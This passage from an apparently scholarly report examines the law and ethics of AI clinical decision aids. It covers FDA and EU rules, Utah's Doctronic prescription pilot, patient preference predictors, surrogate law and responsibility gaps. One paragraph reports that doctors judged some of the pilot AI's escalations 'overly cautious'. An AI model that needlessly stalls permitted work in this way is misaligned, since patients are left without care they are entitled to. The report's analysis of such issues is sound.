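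A plan for the invented aid might allow new profiles whose weights stay within stated limits. The developer would test each profile on 200 cases not used to build it, and release it only if the aid agreed with the chosen person on at least 170 (85%). The aid would also have to keep listing comfort care wherever that was a reasonable option.

The 85% test would measure fidelity but not safety, because an aid could copy a reckless doctor perfectly. The assessment of benefits and risks would have to cover how the new profile affects patients, such as how many more very old people would spend their last weeks on a ventilator. The FDA could check that number, but deciding whether it was acceptable would require a value judgment. One way to avoid that judgment would be to limit the plan to weightings that a survey had found among practising intensivists.

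Some changes would not fit in a plan. The FDA expects developers to describe specific modifications that they can test, which rules out an open text box where a hospital can enter any instruction. A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so a developer could not use one to turn an aid for weekly reviews into an emergency triage system. The plan would need to describe replacing the underlying language model as a separate change, and the developer should then retest every profile, because models differ in how closely they follow the same setting.

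An aid that is not a device needs no plan, so its developer can change the default values without telling the FDA. But if the update also hid the basis of the recommendations, the aid could become a device.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In all these examples a clinician makes the final decision, but Utah is testing software that may eventually act with much less supervision. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, all for chronic conditions. The AI may not prescribe controlled substances, start new drugs or change a treatment plan.

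The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Supervision decreases in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
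- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

In return, the state's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for using AI to authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. Nor will it discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and it does not change the legal remedies of anyone harmed. The company must also protect the state bodies involved against claims arising from its work.

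Doctronic's malpractice insurance explicitly covers the AI. According to Medical Economics (2026), company officials say the policy is meant to hold the technology to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes this coverage as contractual and suggests it may influence how courts assign responsibility, but the agreement does not require the company to carry insurance. A policy can ensure that money is available, but a court would still decide what standard applies. For a value choice, a standard "comparable to a human clinician" would also not specify which clinician to use for comparison.

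Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Covington lists AI-generated renewals among the products that the January guidance does not squarely address. Software that authorises a renewal itself probably fails the condition that it only give recommendations to a professional.

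In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

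Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor asked for more information instead of agreeing, a second doctor reviewed the case. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either doctor was counted. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests, and doctors judged 31% of these escalations "overly cautious", or about 9% of all requests.

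The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. About seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, whereas the agreement specifies full review. The state can amend the company's plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

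Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would be a value choice as well as a technical one, because approving more renewals can prevent some patients from running out of a drug they need but keep others on a drug they should have stopped. Doctronic would be making that choice if it moved the threshold. The agreement requires the company to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain, but not how the system is set to balance these two risks.

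Prescription renewals leave limited room for values, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the state approved three more pilots in October, in which AI could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Writing a care plan can involve choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson saying that Utah is considering shared liability. If the state adopts it, whoever sets such a system's priorities would be an obvious party to include.

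### European device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for advice that a clinician can review. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. In Snitem and Philips France (2017), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a program that helped doctors prescribe drugs in intensive care and anaesthesia. The court held that a function is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it does not act directly on the body. An aid that recommends full treatment for a particular patient would be hard to distinguish from such a function.

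European regulators therefore argue more about how risky the software is than about whether giving advice makes it a device. Under Rule 11 of the Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs an independent assessment by a notified body.

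Under the wording of Rule 11, the hypothetical intensive-care aid looks like class III. Official EU guidance also considers how far the software determines the decision, so a developer could argue that the aid only informs Dr B and belongs in a lower class. The European Commission proposed a more lenient version of the rule in December 2025. The Regulation applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, which has its own rules derived from older EU directives.

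The manufacturer must also show that the device's risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. A notified body assessing an aid that copies Dr A would face the same value judgment as the FDA does with a change control plan.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. A decision aid can be high-risk either because it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body or because the Act lists its use as high-risk. The listed uses include emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services.

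These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The invented intensive-care aid would probably have until August 2028, while an emergency triage aid would have to comply by December 2027 because emergency triage is a listed use. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities face additional rules.

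The provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's performance, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that never told Dr B about the value setting would struggle to show that it had met this last duty, because Dr B could not fully interpret the recommendation.

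Patients have clearer rights when the use is on the list. The deployer must tell them it is using the system. If a resulting decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful, they can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An emergency patient could reasonably argue that the priorities used to rank patients are a main element. The right to an explanation does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so the 82-year-old's family might not have it.

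A deployer can also become the provider, with all the duties that go with it. This happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Choosing Dr A from the developer's menu should not count. Instructing the aid never to recommend stopping ventilation might count, if the developer had not planned for it and it undermined the aid's safety or accuracy.

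A hospital could take the third route without realising it. An emergency department might tell a general-purpose chatbot to rank patients as the department's senior consultant would, and then use the answers. That prompt would probably make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, because the company behind the chatbot never intended it for triage. The Product Liability Directive has its own test for when a hospital becomes a manufacturer, and the two tests could lead to different results.

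### When the score is already the decision

European data protection law offers another basis for looking beyond the clinician's role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A hospital might assume that this cannot apply when Dr B makes the final decision.

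The Court of Justice rejected a similar assumption in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her ability to repay. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

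The same gap could arise with a decision aid. The software company could say that Dr B decided, while Dr B could not explain how the aid had weighed survival against comfort. If doctors in the unit nearly always followed the aid's recommendations, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. The hospital would then need a legal ground for using the aid, such as the patient's explicit consent, and would face stricter conditions because the aid uses health data. Depending on the ground, the patient could also have the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision.

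The comparison is limited because SCHUFA concerned a loan and a score from a separate company, and no equivalent ruling covers a doctor at the bedside. A doctor who examines the patient, talks to the family and sometimes rejects the advice is not drawing on it as strongly as a lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score. The hospital's override records would be important evidence. An override rate of 1% would suggest the doctors were effectively leaving the decision to the aid, unless they could show they had reached the same view independently. English courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

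The ruling could matter to the 82-year-old as well as to regulators, because anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation. But her claim would be about how the hospital and the company used her data, and she would have to show that the breach caused her damage. A court could decide the claim without ruling on Dr A's priorities.

### What regulatory status means for a claim

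Regulatory status mostly affects what evidence exists and who looks responsible. If US law treats the hypothetical aid as a device, the developer's submission to the FDA may show what it tested and which risks it knew about. If not, there may be no such record. Patients cannot sue to enforce the federal device statute, but they may be able to rely on a breach of it in a state-law claim, unless federal law blocks that claim.

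When an aid is not classed as a device, attention tends to fall on the clinician. To qualify for that status, the developer has to present the aid as one that Dr B can review and need not rely on. If Dr B then accepts a recommendation without reviewing it, the developer can argue that Dr B misused the product. That argument would hurt the developer if the aid never disclosed Dr A's priorities, because the family could use the developer's own description to show that the product did not do what it was claimed to do.

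A regulator's permission does not establish that the care was reasonable. Utah's agreement explicitly separates the two, since the licensing division gives up enforcement but patients keep their claims. In Europe, a breach of the AI Act could help a family prove a product defect, but compliance would not by itself defeat a negligence claim. Even if the FDA had cleared the invented hospital's aid with Dr A as an option, Dr B would still have to justify full treatment for this patient, and the committee might have to justify choosing Dr A.

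## What changes when the values copied are the patient's own?

The hospital in the invented case could have set the aid to mirror the patient instead of Dr A. That would have removed the most obvious objection, because the law gives her wishes weight that it never gives another doctor's preferences. But she could not say what she wanted on the night she arrived, so the aid would have had to predict it, and nobody could have asked her whether the prediction was right.

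Substituted judgment means deciding for an incapacitated patient as that patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances, and a moral claim that others should choose the same. An aid can help only with the factual question. In the United States, the authority to act on the answer belongs to a surrogate, a person who decides on the patient's behalf. The patient may have appointed one, but if not, most states direct doctors to a relative, chosen by a fixed order of relationships (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

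### How well surrogates predict

Shalowitz and colleagues summarised 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation in imagined illnesses, and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either. Dr B would probably guess the 82-year-old's wishes less accurately than the patient's daughter would.

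It is less clear whether discussing treatment preferences helps surrogates predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences predicted them considerably better. Overall, that paper found median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%.

Some of the error may come from the surrogates themselves. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports research suggesting that surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia contribute to what they recommend. Even a perfect record of what a patient once wanted can also be out of date, because patients change their minds. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients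 changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

### Two kinds of predictor

A population-based predictor infers a patient's wishes from what similar people want. Shalowitz and colleagues built a very simple one from American survey data. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the patient had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On relatively easy scenarios, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates.

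With the invented figures used earlier, the 82-year-old had a 10% chance of surviving without severe disability, so this rule would predict that she wanted treatment. It would predict the same for everyone with her prospects, including those who would have refused. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it as using large surveys to link people's treatment preferences to their age, religion, education, values and experiences.

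Critics objected that a prediction based on other people does not respect the individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material specific to one patient, such as emails, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. Doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want.

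### Tests so far

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, describes the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

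In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, an earlier paper on the same Swiss survey, 65.2% of respondents wanted CPR. If the two samples were similar, a program that answered "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65 times in 100, only five or six fewer than the best model.

The earlier paper also found that only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving CPR outside hospital, and that people who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A predictor trained on such answers learns preferences that rest partly on a factual mistake, which a doctor talking to the patient could have corrected.

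A later test had a higher score but was much smaller. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people in Singapore to train a GPT-4o prototype as their proxy in five CPR scenarios. The prototype agreed with them 86.7% of the time, which is 65 of 75 decisions if everyone completed all five. The participants had told the system their preferences in every round, which an unconscious patient cannot do. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page cites this result for a "patient co-pilot" now in development, meant to show the values behind each suggestion.

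*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and had language models answer a social survey as each of them would. The models matched people's answers about 85% as often as people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, the models would have matched 68%.

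Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and formally tested the system they proposed. Even a model given the right values may not act on them, since Basu found that models acknowledged patients' stated preferences but didn't change their recommendations much.

### Prediction and permission

Annoni argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* that following even very accurate predictions of a patient's preferences would not amount to respecting the patient's autonomy, because autonomy involves making the decision and not just receiving the preferred treatment. He accepts that such tools could honour a patient's identity and ease the burden on surrogates. Starke and Jox add in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that software cannot take moral responsibility for a value judgment. They also point out that doctors can often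 check a diagnosis afterwards, but nobody can check what a patient who has died would have wanted.

Earp and colleagues reply that the predictor would only supply information to the people who decide, and that no surrogate can offer certainty either. For a patient with no relatives or friends, they think the alternative may be a decision with no personal input. This answers the objection if people treat the output as information, but not if a hospital treats it as the patient's consent.

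The reply from Earp and colleagues also leaves someone other than the patient choosing some of the values. They want the system to predict what fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what she would have said. If a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse an intravenous drug, for example, they would not want the predictor to refuse it for her. Somebody must then decide which of a patient's likely refusals express her values and which express only fear. A developer who makes that decision in the software is choosing part of the value setting, even though the aid is presented as following the patient's own values.

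A patient could give permission in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a predictor to decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents supported including a predictor in decisions about them. Many patients might welcome some use of a predictor, but not necessarily agree to let it decide.

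### What a patient's writings can prove

People rarely write about ventilators, and what they post online may be meant to impress. Earp and colleagues accept that social media can misrepresent someone, but note that people also present themselves selectively when they talk to doctors about future care. They suggest interviews and questionnaires as better sources. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, so a model could treat poor documentation as evidence of what a patient wanted.

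Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's writings contain clear evidence of her wishes, doctors and relatives should read that evidence, which makes the predictor unnecessary. If the writings lack such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns learned from other people, and its answer may still sound like her.

Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that opposes withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she told a close friend, but not her family, that she had begun to doubt it. A model fine-tuned on all her messages would probably repeat the older view because it appears more often. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would show both sets of messages word for word, with dates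 and recipients, and leave the family and doctors to weigh them. She acknowledges that this could expose secrets, including other people's.

Earp and colleagues finished their reply before Marchegiani's article was accepted, so they do not answer her directly. They suggest that a predictor could support its answer by citing evidence such as an old email in which the patient wrote about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. But Marchegiani points out that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message. The family would have to find the email themselves, and they would then have that evidence without the prediction.

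Her dilemma is weaker where the evidence is indirect. A good model might detect something in hundreds of remarks about independence, pain and family that no single message reveals, but nobody has shown that a model can do this for treatment decisions. The search tool has a clear legal advantage either way, because a court can assess a dated message to a friend much as it assesses a witness's memory of a conversation.

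### Pressure on families

Starke and Jox expect that once a predictor has a better record than surrogates, nobody will feel able to contradict it, so it will in effect decide. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to use it and should receive counselling if they do. They add that hospital policy should keep humans responsible. A reviewer of their article objected that even an optional predictor could make relatives feel obliged to use it. Earp and colleagues agreed this was possible and proposed small studies to measure the pressure before any wider use.

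Surrogates seem interested in preference predictors but protective of their own role. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a major theme was that they, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Some surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. A policy that keeps the daughter formally responsible would not help her much if she felt unable to disagree with the predictor, because she would take the blame for a system she did not control, like a doctor in the same position.

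### Who has authority in law?

Refolo and colleagues left the legal questions about predictors to a later study, so applying the following rules to them is an inference.

American surrogates have both authority and legal protection. Under the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model law that several states have adopted, a surrogate must be an individual, so software cannot be one. A surrogate is not liable for decisions made in good faith, and a doctor who follows them in good faith and within accepted medical standards is also protected. Nobody can sue the software itself, but its developer does not share the surrogate's protection.

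States differ on how much proof of a patient's wishes a surrogate needs. Nancy Cruzan had been unconscious since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted to stop her tube feeding. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally, but Missouri's Supreme Court found this unreliable as evidence of her wishes. In Cruzan v Director, Missouri Department of Health (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of an incapacitated patient's wishes before life-sustaining treatment stops, and that it need not defer to the family. Former co-workers later recalled other conversations, and a Missouri judge allowed the feeding to end.

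California applied a similar standard in Conservatorship of Wendland (2001) to a man who was conscious but severely disabled and had not appointed anyone to decide for him. He had made general remarks about not wanting to live in such a condition, and the court found them insufficient. In many other cases, state laws let surrogates decide on less evidence.

A prediction from population data would be very weak evidence under the stricter standard, because a finding that 70% of similar people would refuse treatment does not show that this patient ever expressed a view. A personalised predictor has the same weakness unless someone can produce the patient's statements behind its answer. Cruzan's case shows that even statements a patient actually made may be too vague.

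In England, the test is instead the patient's best interests, and the Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives relatives no authority merely because they are relatives. A patient can appoint an attorney, who must be an individual and can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly says so. Otherwise the treating doctor usually decides, considering the patient's wishes and her family's views. If there is nobody suitable to consult about the patient's interests, the NHS must normally involve an independent advocate in serious treatment decisions, except in an emergency.

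In Aintree University Hospitals v James (2013), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the test is still best interests, not substituted judgment, but that the decision-maker should consider the patient's point of view. The patient's likely choice can be decisive. In Briggs v Briggs (2016), a judge allowed doctors to stop feeding a brain-injured police officer because his family's evidence showed with sufficient certainty that he would have refused.

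A prediction fits more easily into the English test, because a doctor may consider any relevant evidence of what the patient valued. It would count for less than a written statement, and the doctor would still have to consult the family where practicable. Singapore is closer to England than to the United States on this point. Sim and colleagues note that doctors there need not follow an advance care plan or an appointed proxy on resuscitation, but must consider the patient's best interests.

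### If the prediction is wrong

Suppose the aid predicts that the 82-year-old would refuse treatment, her daughter agrees, and the patient dies. A letter then turns up in which the patient had asked for every chance to live. In a state that follows the model law, the daughter would probably not be liable if she honestly believed the prediction. She could lose that protection if she had known about the letter and used the aid as an excuse to ignore it. Dr B would probably also be protected for following the daughter's decision, provided that comfort care met accepted medical standards. The family's remaining claim would be against the developer or the hospital, for supplying or using an unreliable predictor.

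The legal position changes if Dr B relies on the prediction without asking the daughter. An American doctor who could have reached the daughter would have ignored the person with authority to decide. In England, the Act protects doctors who reasonably believe that a patient lacks capacity and that the treatment is in the patient's best interests, but it does not excuse negligence. Dr B would have trouble showing that the belief about best interests was reasonable after using the aid's answer instead of phoning the daughter.

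The daughter might also reject a prediction that later proves correct. If she acted in good faith, an American court would be unlikely to hold her liable, and the accuracy figures suggest why. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time and surrogates 68%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right:

- Aid right, surrogate wrong: 0.70 × 0.32 = 0.224
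- Surrogate right, aid wrong: 0.68 × 0.30 = 0.204

The aid is therefore right in 0.224 ÷ 0.428, or about 52%, of disagreements, barely better than chance. If its accuracy rose to 85%, it would be right in about 73% of them, and Dr B would have a stronger reason to ask the daughter why she disagreed. If Dr B still thought the daughter was ignoring the patient's wishes, Dr B should seek an ethics consultation or a court's decision, because following the aid instead would mean acting without the daughter's authority.

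### Life prolonged against a patient's wishes

In Doctors Hospital of Augusta v Alicea (2016), Georgia's Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who bypassed a patient's surrogate. Bucilla Stephenson, aged 91, had appointed her granddaughter, Jacqueline Alicea, to make decisions for her and stated that she did not want her life prolonged in certain circumstances. Alicea told the hospital not to put her grandmother on a ventilator without calling first. A doctor ordered ventilation, and staff began it without calling Alicea. The doctor and hospital claimed the immunity that Georgia gives to providers who rely in good faith on an agent's decision. The court refused to end the case on that ground because there was evidence that the doctor had relied on his own judgment, not on Alicea's decision. A doctor who followed a predictor over a surrogate's objection would have the same difficulty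 claiming immunity.

Even a family that proves a violation may receive little compensation. In Anderson v St. Francis-St. George Hospital (1996), a nurse in Ohio revived Edward Winter, aged 82, despite an instruction not to resuscitate him. He had a stroke two days later and lived, partly paralysed, for almost two years. Ohio's Supreme Court refused to award damages for the extra life because it did not think a court could judge whether living with a disability was worse than dying. The estate could have received damages for an injury from the resuscitation, but it had no evidence that the resuscitation had caused the stroke.

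Courts can avoid that comparison by compensating specific losses. In 2019 a Montana jury awarded the estate of Rodney Knoepfle about $209,000 for medical costs and $200,000 for suffering after a hospital revived him against his instructions. English awards and settlements have been smaller. A paralysed woman known as Ms B received a nominal £100 in 2002 after a hospital kept her on a ventilator despite her competent refusal. In 2017 an NHS trust paid £45,000 to settle a claim by Brenda Grant's family. The trust had misplaced her advance decision and then tube-fed her for 22 months.

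All these patients had refused treatment themselves or through someone they had appointed. A predicted refusal is legally much weaker. If Dr B treated the 82-year-old in an emergency despite the aid's prediction that she would refuse, this would probably not be battery, because she had not refused anything. Her family would have to argue that Dr B was negligent to disregard the prediction, and then put a value on the life she did not want.

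American doctors might therefore see more legal danger in wrongly withholding treatment than in wrongly giving it, since a death can lead to a conventional wrongful-death claim. The difference may be smaller in England, where an adult daughter cannot claim the fixed bereavement award. In both countries, a developer worried about lawsuits could be tempted to bias a predictor towards treatment when its prediction is uncertain. A setting presented as the patient's own values would then partly reflect the developer's fear of being sued.

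### The intensive-care case with the patient's values

Now suppose the 82-year-old had completed a questionnaire two years earlier and given the hospital permission to build a profile from it. On the night she arrives, the aid estimates a 35% chance that she would want full treatment and recommends comfort care. The table shows how this would probably change the parties' duties.

| Duty | Aid mirrors Dr A | Aid mirrors the patient |
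|---|---|---|
| Justifying the setting | Hospital must defend choosing Dr A | Hospital must show that it had permission and that the profile was sound and recent |
| Copying the person accurately | Accuracy does not make Dr A's values relevant to her care | Accuracy matters directly, because the law asks about her wishes |
| Finding out what she wanted | Dr B and any surrogate | No change, though they have one more piece of evidence |
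| Making the decision | Surrogate in the US; usually Dr B in England | No change |
| Offering only clinically reasonable treatment | Dr B | No change |

The developer is probably accountable for more when the aid copies the patient's own values. When it copied Dr A's, the family could accept that the copy was perfect and still object to the choice of Dr A. With the patient's values, they would probably complain that the copy was poor, and they could support this with her questionnaire, her messages and the developer's own test results. The patient is now the chosen person, but a careless answer on her questionnaire would not normally excuse a hospital that never checked whether she understood the questions.

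Dr B should not withhold treatment that night based on the 35% alone. If nobody can reach the daughter and there is no valid refusal on file, Dr B could start treatment, as before, and review it in the morning. The prediction would give the team a reason to look for the daughter sooner and to ask her about what the patient wrote. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which uses neuro-intensive care as its example, argues that predictors must be designed for urgent decisions like this one to be clinically useful.

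The hospital could have made better use of the profile two years earlier. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to have the predictor draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct it. In England, an instruction simply to follow the aid would not be a binding refusal, because an advance decision must specify the treatment. If it refuses life-sustaining treatment, it must also be in writing, signed and witnessed. But if the patient had read the draft, corrected any errors and signed it in the required form, Dr B would have had the patient's own decision to follow.

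## Where would nobody be accountable, and what would close the gaps?

A signed directive leaves little doubt about who made the choice. Without one, the family in the invented case could find that Dr B, the hospital committee, Dr A and the developer each have a good defence. Philosophers were debating harms for which nobody seems responsible long before hospitals had language models. Part of that debate applies to value settings, but unlike the machines those philosophers had in mind, a value setting may be somebody's deliberate choice.

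### The dispute about responsibility gaps

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias began with the common view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. When a machine keeps learning after delivery, its behaviour comes to depend on what it has encountered, so its maker cannot reliably predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

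Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes pick unexpected targets, the commanding officer did not pick this one, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers or the officer. He also thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

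Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people were using one name for several problems. They separated four, and the invented hospital could have any of them:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody is a fair target for blame, as when Dr B and the committee both acted reasonably.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain what happened. Dr B might be unable to tell the daughter why the aid preferred full treatment.
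- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public institution, such as an NHS trust that does not know how its own aid weighs survival.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. Committee members who think they are configuring software may never ask what the setting does to very old patients.

Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with who gets blamed than with whether anyone does. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she examined cases including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, and argued that the human operators took blame for failures in systems they only partly controlled. They protected the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Dr B could be blamed in the same way,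 and the mock-jury research that Bettelheim reported suggests that disagreeing with the aid increases that risk.

### Does choosing the values narrow the gap?

Matthias's argument applies less strongly to a value setting than to a machine that acquires its priorities unpredictably. The invented committee knew it was choosing whose values the aid would follow, and it could have asked to see how the choice affected sample patients. Sparrow's officer sends out a weapon and hopes it attacks the right targets, but a hospital that selects long trials of aggressive treatment should expect more patients like the 82-year-old to spend weeks on a ventilator.

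But choosing a policy is different from choosing what happens to one patient. The committee did not know about the 82-year-old, and if the aid copied Dr A badly, the committee did not choose the policy the aid followed either. Committees also divide a choice among several people, so if three of the five members voted for Dr A, each could point out that the decision needed two other votes. The law handles this fairly well, because the family can sue the hospital without showing which member was most to blame.

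Matthias's worry fully applies when nobody knew there was a choice. The hospital may have kept the developer's default, or a technician may have changed the model's reasoning level without knowing that this would alter its priorities. Someone caused the setting in each case, but nobody selected the values.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (John Danaher, 2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions sacrifice something important whichever option people take, and making them is a psychological and social burden that delegating to machines might reduce. An intensive-care doctor at four in the morning may find this attractive. But the argument does not work well for an aid that mirrors Dr A, because the hospital has delegated the decision to a colleague's values and a committee's vote, and the family can blame both once they learn about them.

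People who run hospitals usually use "gap" in a more practical sense. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses "accountability vacuum" to mean responsibilities that nobody has clearly assigned or properly carried out, not an absence of law. She distinguishes legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction is useful because a remedy can improve one without changing the others. A hospital could investigate the 82-year-old's case thoroughly, apologise and change the setting, and still not be liable to her for negligence.

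### When every choice was reasonable

Suppose that competent intensivists would support what Dr B did, the committee had sensible reasons for choosing Dr A, Dr A answered the test scenarios honestly, and the aid copied him accurately. The choice of Dr A's values still decided the outcome, because with another colleague's values the aid would have recommended comfort care and Dr B would have agreed. A negligence claim would fail because nobody breached a duty of care.

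Whether this counts as a gap is debatable. Patients have never been able to sue just because the doctor on the next shift would have made a different reasonable choice. The law deliberately leaves patients to bear such losses. But the aid changes how often the same choice recurs on the unit, and Chandak and colleagues warn of the same effect on a larger scale if many hospitals rely on one model.

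As a remedy, the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) symposium has proposed disclosing an aid's default priorities on a "Values In the Model" label, which Basu likens to the nutrition label on food. The priorities fall into two groups. Allocative values concern how the aid distributes resources and how its supplier makes money, while individual-care values concern matters such as risk, quality of life and the patient's preferences. The invented hospital's label might state that the aid recommends continuing intensive treatment for longer than many doctors would.

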